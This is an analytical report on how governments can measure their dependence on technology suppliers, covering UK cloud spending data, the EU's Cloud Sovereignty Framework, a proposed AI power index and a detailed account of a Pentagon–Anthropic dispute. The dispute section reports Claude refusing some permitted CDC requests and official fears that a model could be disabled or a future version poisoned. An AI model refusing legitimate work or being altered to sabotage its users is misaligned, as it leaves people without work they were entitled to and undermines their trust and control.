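The share of critical functions that run on one supplier depends heavily on which functions count as critical. If a ministry runs 14 of 20 critical functions on one supplier, the share is 70%, but adding 20 minor functions that run elsewhere to the list lowers it to 35%. An assessor should therefore settle the list before looking at suppliers, for example by including only functions whose failure would seriously harm people within three days.

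Competition is hard to measure because British public bodies often buy through frameworks, which are lists of suppliers that a central purchasing body has approved in advance. The listed suppliers compete for some purchases but not others, so the framework's name alone doesn't show whether there was a contest. Tussell, a company that tracks public contracts, found in *The Tech Titans* (2025) that the 150 largest technology suppliers won 56% of their contracts through frameworks or similar arrangements in 2023/24. According to Fallon's *Digital Procurement*, the National Audit Office put digital purchases through the main central frameworks at £9bn a year.

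Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition said in Computer Weekly's *Breaking the stranglehold* that officials had directly awarded some cloud contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds, although official guidance reserved direct awards for small or urgent purchases. She also said "committed spend" agreements tied departments more tightly to Amazon. Her coalition represents competitors of the largest suppliers and she named no contracts, but an assessor can check the claim against award notices.

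Audit rights are of little use without the means to exercise them. According to Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?*, Scottish police forces that used Microsoft 365 did not know which countries might hold their data, and Microsoft would not tell them. A more systematic study, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. It found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computers, data, funding or access to models never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and doesn't cover government audits of cloud contracts, but an auditor who can inspect a system only on the supplier's machines and with the supplier's permission faces a similar problem.

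### What the UK figures count

The best-known figures on Britain's dependence cover more than 1,100 public bodies, including departments, councils, police forces and NHS organisations. In the financial year 2023/24, 95% of them bought hyperscale cloud services, and counting software that runs on those services raises the share to 99%. Of the £17.7bn that public bodies paid the 150 largest technology suppliers, £9.9bn went to hyperscalers or their resellers.

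*Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) attributes these figures to a Computer Weekly survey of internet records, but they come from the magazine's earlier splinternet article, which used Tussell's payment data. The correct source matters because it explains how Computer Weekly classified the suppliers. The magazine could identify only Amazon Web Services under its own name, so it looked for companies accredited to resell cloud services and found about 30, including Bytes, Softcat and Capgemini. It also counted Oracle and IBM as hyperscalers.

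The magazine acknowledges that the resellers often provide consultancy too, but it appears to have counted everything public bodies paid them. If so, a council that bought only laptops from Softcat would be among the 95%.

Two comparisons suggest that £9.9bn is far too high as an estimate of cloud spending. It is nearly as much as the CMA's £10.5bn total for all UK cloud spending in 2024, which would leave almost nothing for private businesses. A government blog post, *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), cites an official estimate of "more than £1 billion" a year for the whole public sector, while Computer Weekly's figure for HM Revenue & Customs alone is £1.01bn. The £9.9bn is better described as the public-sector income of companies whose products include hyperscale cloud.

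The total is also uncertain. Tussell reported that the 150 suppliers received £16.5bn, or 84% of the £19.6bn that public bodies spent directly with technology companies. Computer Weekly reported £17.7bn but the same 84% share. Tussell may have updated its data between the two publications, and the difference is too small to change the overall finding.

The finding that nearly every public body buys something from these companies is still believable, since Microsoft's office software is so common. But a council that hosts a test website on Azure counts the same as a department that uses Azure to pay pensions. Even perfect spending data would not show which functions depend on a supplier or how long they would take to move. A login system may cost very little but stop everything else when it fails. And if a supplier halves its price, its share of the budget falls, but the department depends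 on it as much as before.

Public internet records offer a different kind of evidence, since they reveal who handles an organisation's email and hosts its websites. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined these records for 19 departments and 10 councils. It found 2,823 connections, of which 466 led to Microsoft, 264 to Google and 137 to Amazon. It attributed 1,894, about two thirds, to the government's own or local infrastructure. Outsiders can collect these records without permission, but the records cover only the parts of a system that face the internet, so they would not reveal where a department calculates benefit payments.

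Britain has no official measure of how dependent its public bodies are on technology suppliers. In January 2026, 45 MPs signed a motion that criticised "inadequate exit or substitution planning" and asked for a national strategy. In February, DSIT told Computer Weekly that work was continuing and that there was no single agreed definition of digital sovereignty, which roughly means a state's control over the technology it relies on. Departments can measure their exit times without an agreed definition.

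### The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

Officials in Brussels score cloud suppliers under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which has eight objectives, each with a weight.

| Objective | What officials assess | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Ownership, financing and decision-making in the EU | 15% |
| Legal | Exposure to foreign laws and orders | 10% |
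| Data and AI | Control of encryption keys, location of data, origin of AI models | 10% |
| Operational | Ease of moving away, and European staff able to run the service | 15% |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software, and visibility of subcontractors | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards, open-source code and documentation | 15% |
| Security | Certification, monitoring and independent audits | 10% |
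| Environment | Energy use, emissions and reuse of equipment | 5% |

Officials divide a bidder's points for each objective by the maximum available, multiply by the weight and add up the results:

Sovereignty score = Σ (points ÷ maximum points) × weight

They also give each bidder a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) for each objective:

- SEAL-0: companies or governments outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
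- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce.
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends materially on suppliers outside the EU.
- SEAL-3: outsiders have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependence.

Bidders must reach a required level to qualify, and the score then helps to rank those that do. According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a bidder's overall level is the lowest it achieves on any objective.

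The Commission first used the framework for a contract worth up to €180m over six years, which required bids to reach at least SEAL-2. According to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), three of the four winning bids reached SEAL-3. The fourth, led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached SEAL-2 and partly relies on Google technology that European companies operate.

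Critics object to scoring sovereignty. CISPE's *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025), a statement by a trade association of European cloud providers, compares sovereignty to organic food, which either meets the standard or does not. It dismisses the score as "an average of weighted averages" and predicts that most European providers would do worse than foreign hyperscalers. CISPE's members would benefit from a stricter rule, and the first tender does not support the prediction. The food comparison also ignores differences of degree, because a service that can run for a year without its foreign supplier is safer than one that would fail within an hour.

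EuroStack (2025), a campaign for European technology, makes a better proposal, to require European legal control as a condition of entry instead of treating it as one weighted factor among several. PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* points out that the framework lets each buyer set the minimum SEAL level. If a buyer chose SEAL-2, a bidder at that level could beat one at SEAL-4 on the weighted score.

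That contest is unlikely at present, because the Commission concedes that dependence on foreign chips and other hardware makes SEAL-4 unrealistic. The more practical concern is that SEAL-2 allows a service to depend on outside technology for updates and security patches. If access to that technology ended, the service would keep running without them, which may be good enough for an archive of public maps but is risky for a tax system.

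The European Commission went too far when it described SEAL-3 services as immune from disruption by non-EU suppliers. These services still need foreign chips, and the Commission admits that it relied partly on bidders' declarations, which took considerable effort to check. The framework also measures foreign control much better than dependence. A European company could score well on most objectives while running every critical function of a ministry that has no realistic way to stop using it.

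In June 2026, the Commission proposed a law that would require governments to assess these risks for public cloud services and sort them into four levels (Agence Europe, *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*). It was still a proposal in November (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026). Warso and Irion object that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at the lowest level and that the assessment would leave out hardware (*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, 2026). Leaving out hardware makes the test possible to pass, but it also means officials should not treat a high level as protection against American export controls on chips.

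### How weighting can hide a fatal dependence

Suppose one cloud service gets full marks on seven of the Commission's objectives and none on the legal objective, because a foreign government can order it to stop at any time. A second service gets 80% on everything:

First service: 100% − 10% = 90%

Second service: 80%

The first service ranks higher even though one letter could shut it down. The weighted score lets good documentation and low energy use offset the legal risk, but they can't make up for a service that has stopped. The Commission's rule that the overall level is the lowest level reached on any objective would catch this problem, provided the buyer sets the minimum high enough.

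Multiplying scores instead of adding them helps less than one might expect. The United Nations' Human Development Index has used a geometric mean since 2010, partly so that a high score in one area compensates less for a low score in another. If the first service scored 10% on the legal objective and full marks elsewhere, a geometric mean with the same weights would give:

0.1^0.1 ≈ 79%

Only a score of zero would bring the total to zero. An assessor should therefore print the lowest score next to any average.

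In its survey of internet records, Computer Weekly rated the Department for Transport among the "least entangled" bodies, although 79% of the department's identified connections were with Google. The magazine calculated its entanglement score by dividing the number of unique supplier connections by the total number of connections. By that method, a department with 100 connections to one company would score lower than one with 100 connections spread over ten, even though the first depends much more on a single supplier.

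### The AI Power Disparity Index

The measures so far describe only one side of the relationship. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a way to compare the power of each side over the other. They build on Dahl's idea that power is a relation between two parties, so they would not begin by giving Microsoft or a government a single score for its total power. They would record six things about A's power over B:

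- Bases are the resources A can draw on, such as money, data, computing power or legal authority.
- Means are the ways A uses them, such as passing a law or withdrawing a service.
- Scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect.
- Degree is how much A changes the probability of each action.
- Cost to A is what it costs A to exert the influence.
- Cost to B is what it costs B to comply.

The degree of a supplier's power over a decision is how much the supplier changes the probability of that decision. If a ministry has an 80% chance of adopting a rule, and a supplier's threat to leave reduces it to 50%, the degree is 30 percentage points. As with Dahl's test, the first probability is always an estimate.

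Kim and colleagues start with four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society. They do not aim for equal power among these groups, since a government ought to have more power to regulate than a company. They think the technology sector has gained the most power, but they infer this from trends such as growing private investment and more capable models.

The index is still a design and has no scores. Under the proposal, experts from all four groups would choose the indicators and data through the Delphi method. The proposal also warns that the six dimensions may not be comparable, so adding them into one figure could mislead in the same way as a weighted sovereignty score.

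The broad groups make the design less useful for assessing a particular arrangement. "Government" includes both the US Commerce Department and a Dutch ministry affected by its orders, and "technology sector" includes both Amazon and its smallest customers. Like Dahl's test, the design also focuses on power that someone exercises, so it could miss the influence a supplier has because officials anticipate its objections. An assessor can avoid the first problem by naming the two organisations, and reduce the second by recording what each could do as well as what it has done.

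### A department with an 18-month gap

Take an imaginary department that runs 14 of its 20 critical functions on one supplier. It pays the supplier 40% of its technology budget, would need 24 months to move everything, and has a contract that guarantees six months' notice before the service ends:

14 ÷ 20 = 70% of critical functions

24 − 6 = 18 months of exposure

If the supplier gave notice today, the department would have to go without some functions for up to 18 months or accept whatever terms the supplier set for staying longer. The supplier's 40% share of spending understates this dependence, because it covers 70% of the critical work.

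The 24 months is the time for the slowest function. Suppose three functions need 24 months and the other eleven need six. The average exit time is:

(3 × 24 + 11 × 6) ÷ 14 ≈ 9.9 months

Eleven functions have no gap and three have a gap of 18 months, but subtracting the notice period from this average would give an exposure of only about four months. If those three include paying benefits, the department should start with them, even if moving the other eleven would improve its overall share much faster.

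The department could reduce the gap to 12 months either by negotiating a 12-month notice period or by shortening the exit time to 18 months, which it could do by rehearsing the move and keeping its data in standard formats. The second option is safer because notice helps only if the supplier is able and willing to honour the contract. A foreign order can take effect in hours, and a supplier can go bankrupt. UKCloud, which specialised in public-sector work, was forced into liquidation in October 2022, according to Tech Monitor. With no notice, the gap would be 24 months with the original exit time but 18 with the shorter one.

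Suppose the department's technology budget is £100m a year and the supplier's worldwide revenue is £50bn. We can then use Kim and colleagues' six dimensions to roughly compare the department's power with the supplier's.

| Dimension | Supplier's power over the department | Department's power over the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Control of the systems behind 14 critical functions | £40m a year in payments |
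| Means | Giving notice, raising prices at renewal | Refusing to renew, buying new systems elsewhere |
| Scope | Prices, contract terms, possibly policy | Prices, service quality, contract terms |
| Degree | High until the department can leave | Low, unless other public bodies join in |
| Cost of using it | Lost revenue and a worse reputation | The cost of moving, and up to 18 months without some functions |
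| Cost to the other side | Higher payments if it complies, a possible 18-month gap if it refuses | A lower price if it complies, the loss of 0.08% of revenue if it refuses |

The last row includes the cost of refusing, which Kim and colleagues do not list separately in their main definition. It matters because a threat usually works only when refusing would leave the threatened party worse off than complying. In this example the supplier has much more leverage, but a government that bought for all its departments together might offer the supplier £2bn a year instead of £40m. The government could also use its legal powers if the supplier has staff or assets within its reach.

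### Indicators on one page

An assessor should record the date and source of each indicator and repeat the assessment every year. They should keep the warning signs separate, because a good result on one cannot offset a serious problem on another. An exit gap for an essential function deserves action even if all the other results are good. The revenue thresholds below are rules of thumb.

| Indicator | Where to look | Warning sign |
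|---|---|---|
| **Dependence** | | |
| Critical functions | Function list and system diagrams | One supplier or one login system lies beneath most of them |
| Spending | Itemised invoices | Discounts that the body loses if it buys elsewhere |
| Competition | Award notices and contract changes | Repeated direct awards, extensions or single bids |
| Exit gap | Trial move and termination clause | Exit time is longer than the notice period |
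| In-house capacity | Staff records and repair logs | No public employee can restore the system |
| Audit | Past audit reports | The supplier decides what auditors see |
| **Balance of power** | | |
| Supplier's need for the government | Company accounts | Under 1% of revenue, so the supplier can easily leave, or over 50%, so it can hardly refuse an order |
| Foreign control | Ownership records, sanctions and export law | Another government can stop the service without going through a local court |
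| Retaliation | Contracts cancelled after a dispute | A supplier that objects to one use loses unrelated work |
| **Law and oversight** | | |
| Emergency powers | Official notices | Officials keep renewing an exemption from normal purchasing rules |
| Immunity | New laws and contract terms | People harmed by the system can no longer sue anyone |
| Secret rules | Published guidance and legislators' questions | Officials apply criteria that legislators and judges cannot read |
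| Watchdogs | Budgets and appointments | The government dismisses an inspector or cuts an auditor's budget after criticism |
| Courts | Judgments and what followed | Officials or suppliers continue a practice that a court has ruled unlawful |

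## A worked example from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a good test case for these methods because the company sued and the government had to file its internal records in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts with dates.

### From contract talks to a ban

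American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The military used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms, and at the start of 2026 it was by most accounts the only frontier model in use on classified networks. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

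At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200m. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons on its own and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not set the rules.

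On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
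| 9 January | All military AI contracts must allow "any lawful use" | Hegseth |
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses to drop its two limits | Amodei |
| 27 February | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products | President Trump |
| 27 February | No military supplier may do any business with Anthropic | Hegseth |
| 3 March | Formal designation as a supply-chain risk, under two laws | Hegseth |
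| 5 March | The military must remove Claude within 180 days | The Pentagon's chief information officer |
| 26 March | The February orders and one designation may not take effect for now | Judge Rita Lin, California |
| 8 April | The other designation stays in force during the lawsuit | Three appeals judges, Washington |
| 27 August | The February orders and the first designation are unlawful | Judge Lin |
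| 25 September | The second designation is lawful | The same appeals judges, 2–1 |

Some accounts date the designation to February and others to March, because Hegseth announced it on 27 February, signed it on 3 March and notified Anthropic the next day. Anthropic told the appeals court in its brief that it did not see the determination itself until 19 March.

Congress made none of these decisions. The law behind the first designation required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules also required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but it came from Emil Michael, the technology chief, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. An assessor should treat that as a warning sign whatever the merits of the dispute, because Michael had an interest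 in putting pressure on the supplier he was judging.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth used two laws. The first covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The second covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. Congress lets only the appeals court in Washington review decisions under the second law.

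Judge Lin ruled that the first law concerns covert acts, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given it a hearing first. Michael had written that Anthropic's risk level rose as it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to forbid suppliers from doing business with Anthropic.

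A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the second designation. He wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that its restrictions had stopped government users more than once. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central point, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In Katsas's view, the government had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

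Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must involve deception because it follows words in the statute, such as "sabotage", that do. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first law, so the two rulings conflict mainly over motive. Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term on 24 February, before Amodei's public refusal, which favours Katsas. But Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone recording a security concern, and Michael cited the company's public statements as a reason in his memo, which favours Lin. Officials could well have wanted both to secure the contract term and to make a public example of Anthropic. That would not justify the order to suppliers, which the government did not defend.

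Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the government's side, made a reasonable point about planning in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic's lawyer answered the same concern at the May hearing by saying that the government could simply not buy the model (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). But declining to buy it would not have kept Claude out of contractors' products, which is why the appeals court accepted what it called a "clean break". Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors too, and the Pentagon had not explained why they would fail.

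On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). Morse based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed pro-government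 rulings.

For now, defence contractors may not use Claude on military contracts, but civilian agencies may use it. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force, so the announcement did not defy the court, although it sounded as if it did.

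### What Anthropic could change after delivery

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access the model once the military had installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. A supplier's five powers therefore look quite different for the installed version than for the next one.

| Power | Installed version | Next version |
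|---|---|---|
| Cut off the service | None; the model keeps running | Anthropic can decline to supply it |
| Degrade or alter it | None; the model does not change | Possible through training, though the Pentagon tests each version first |
| Set conditions of use | By contract only, with no technical means to enforce it | By contract and through training |
| Observe the government | None; Anthropic cannot see what users type | None, if the arrangement stays the same |
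| Shape what officials know | Only through habits the model has already learned | The same, but training can change the habits |

The government eventually dropped the claim about a shutdown during an operation and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin gave this little weight because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. The appeals court gave it more weight, reasoning that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court is right that a customer who needs regular improvements depends on whoever makes them. But this is also true of OpenAI and Google, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The argument is therefore a better reason to test every supplier carefully than to exclude one.

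Anthropic's limits or questions caused concern in two publicly known incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in the 3 January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might interfere. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody has identified any step the company took to stop Claude's use.

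Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits if officials called the company in real time. If so, Anthropic would have had a say during operations, but only over what the contract allowed. An officer who ignored the company's answer would have broken the contract, but Claude would have kept working unless its training led it to refuse.

### What each side stood to lose

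The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100m a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", so by at least $2bn:

$2bn ÷ $100m = 20

The orders therefore threatened at least 20 times as much revenue as cancelling the agreement would have. Anthropic made this estimate itself for a lawsuit, and it includes sales through contractors. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the orders, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Effects this far beyond the agreement are a clear warning sign of retaliation.

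The Pentagon risked losing a tool that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities", during what the appeals court called an active military conflict. But the loss was unlikely to be sudden, because the installed model would keep running and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. So the Pentagon's exit time mattered much less than it would for a cloud service that the supplier could shut off.

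### How long replacement took

Civilian agencies dropped Claude far faster than the military did. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. In June the military was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September officials expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

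The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The removal order had allowed 180 days from 5 March, which ended on 1 September:

5 March to 5 October = 214 days

214 − 180 = 34 days late

Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish news report, also puts the delay at more than a month. The Korean outlet iNews24 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, including the Maven Smart System.

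Seven months is a useful measurement of exit time, but a faster exit may have been possible. Officials had a six-month allowance and little reason to hurry, and in early March Michael was still hoping for a deal. The figure may also understate the work that remains, because a department can remove a model before its replacement does the job equally well. It is also uncertain whether every part of the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's models, since the Pentagon's National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the newer Mythos model by April.

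### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban and published part of the text. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It states that the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose. Its contract reportedly describes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight as unintended uses, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses before the ban.

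On paper, OpenAI and Google addressed the same two dangers as Anthropic. But the Pentagon can weaken a limit that refers to its own policy by changing that policy, whereas Anthropic's limits would have stayed until Anthropic agreed to change them. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor that had just won the work, and the full contracts are not public.

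The written terms may also be a poor measure of effective control. OpenAI said it would run its own safety software on the system and keep security-cleared staff involved. If it does, it could have more practical ability to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic had, despite asking for less in writing. An assessor would need to know whether the Pentagon can switch that software off.

### Three readings of the same facts

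The dispute can be read as a company constraining a state, a state punishing a company, or the company's rivals giving the state an alternative. Some evidence supports each reading, but none of it is conclusive.

| Observation | Reading it favours | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic never dropped its two limits | The company constrained the state | The public record shows no operation that the limits prevented |
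| The military used Claude for seven months after calling it a risk | The company constrained the state | Hegseth had planned a gradual handover |
| The ban covered agencies with no military role | The state punished the company | Trump may have wanted one rule for the whole government |
| Michael thought a deal was close the day after the designation | The state punished the company | He may have believed that new terms would remove the risk |
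| OpenAI announced its agreement within hours | Rivals gave the state a way out | Its models still had to be tested and installed |
| The military had reportedly stopped using Claude by October | Rivals gave the state a way out | Outsiders cannot compare the replacements' performance |

Dahl's test helps separate them. The Pentagon denied wanting either use that Anthropic prohibited, so there is little evidence that the limits changed what the Pentagon did. Anthropic did hold a strong position, though, while Claude had no rival on classified networks. The state's power over Anthropic also fails the test in one respect, because the company accepted the loss and kept its limits. The orders did change the behaviour of other companies that used Claude. They may also have changed what rival developers were willing to ask for, but xAI's earlier agreement shows that some developers did not need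 to be threatened.

The presence of rivals best explains how the dispute ended, since Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from". But it does not explain why Hegseth did more than choose another vendor. There is much stronger evidence that the further action was punishment, at least for the February orders.

Classified records could change this assessment, because they would show whether Claude ever refused a military task, whether commanders altered a plan because of Anthropic's terms, and how well the new models perform. If officers had dropped a surveillance project because of the contract, the first reading would be much stronger. If the Pentagon's tests had found hidden behaviour in Claude, the designation would look far more reasonable, though the government did not claim in court that its audit had found any.

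### With one supplier or with ten

If Anthropic had been the only capable developer, Hegseth could not have replaced Claude. He would have had to accept Anthropic's limits, do without the technology, or carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. A monopoly might have given the company more influence over the terms, but it would also have given the government a stronger reason to take control by force.

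With ten capable developers, one company's refusal would hardly matter. Suppose each has a 50% chance of refusing a particular use and decides independently. The chance that all of them refuse is:

One developer: 50%

Four developers: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

Ten developers: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Real companies watch one another. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic, so a shared refusal is more likely than these figures imply. The designation has the opposite effect, because each remaining company has seen what can happen to one that refuses.

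Having ten developers would shorten the Pentagon's exit time only if officials had already approved and tested a second model on the systems that matter. It would do little to reduce dependence elsewhere in the chain. If all ten models ran inside the Maven Smart System, the military could change its model supplier every year and still need Palantir.

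## Testing the claim that competition limits concentration

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies sold comparable models. If most governments have the same choice, they have little to fear from any one AI developer, even though a few companies own most of the chips and data centres. Recent evidence on the market for models strongly supports this argument, but a competitive market doesn't necessarily protect every ministry.

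### The case for competition

No developer stays ahead for long. OpenAI and Anthropic released major new models within four weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Google was closer to the lead than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On 3 December, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, led a separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

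Customers move between developers. An economist at Ramp, which manages companies' spending, said in *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) that billions of dollars of business spending can shift between providers when a new model appears. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of 237 people, found that its respondents routinely used two or three AI assistants.

A government that loses access to proprietary models can fall back on open-weight models, which anyone with enough compute can run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that lost every proprietary model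 that day could have carried on with models roughly as good as the best publicly available ones in early September, or in early June if its security rules excluded Chinese models.

Fable 5, the proprietary model that had reached Ergo's score in June, was the subject of that month's export order. Less than six months later, anyone could download a model with a similar overall score from Amazon, the company that had complained about Fable.

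Some gaps are larger than overall scores suggest. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open model six to seven months behind in hacking skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Fable 5 also led an earlier Kimi model by 92 points on a test of professional work, which on that test's scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. But open models are good enough for a lot of commercial work. In August, Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this was about twice what OpenAI had handled for software developers in March.

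### How far prices have fallen

Developers charge by the token, but a newer model may do better work for the same price, so researchers have to adjust for quality when they compare prices over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five tests. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam with an OpenAI model cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

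*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared the list prices of models across the whole market, adjusting for capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) made a similar adjustment but gave more weight to the most-used models.

| What the measure follows | Source | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score | Roodman and Bye | 92%, or 13-fold |
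| List prices adjusted for capability, weighted by use | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | About 70% |
| List prices adjusted for capability, not weighted by use | Zhu | About 40% |
| List prices of models already on sale | Zhu | About 7% |

The 13-fold figure applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. The last row is closer to what an agency faces when its security approval covers one version of one model. Developers mostly sell better models at similar prices without changing the prices of older ones, and two heavily used models became more expensive when their launch offers ended. An agency that cannot change models therefore gets little benefit from this competition.

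Prices have fallen unevenly. Zhu found no fall in quality-adjusted prices between January and July 2026, and the data did not show that the cost of completing a whole task had fallen. Price competition then increased. On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Woolf (2026) observes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without this cut, Luna would have done worse than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. By late October, Ramp's index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per token had fallen 48% from its February peak.

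These price cuts are good evidence that open models limit what the leading companies can charge, but much weaker evidence that they limit those companies' political leverage. SpaceX's power over Ukraine, for example, did not depend on the price of a Starlink subscription.

### Why Korinek and Vipra expected concentration

*Concentrating Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, explains why a market can have fierce competition and still end up with very few companies. It begins with economies of scale. Training a model costs a great deal before it has any customers, and the cost is the same however many it gets. If training costs $1bn, a developer with 100 million paying users has to recover $10 from each, but a newcomer with 10 million has to recover $100 from each.

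Foundation models also have economies of scope, because one model can do many jobs. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the first version of the study, gives the example of a model that plans holidays and also finds errors in code. A developer that spreads its training costs over both markets can undercut a specialist in either.

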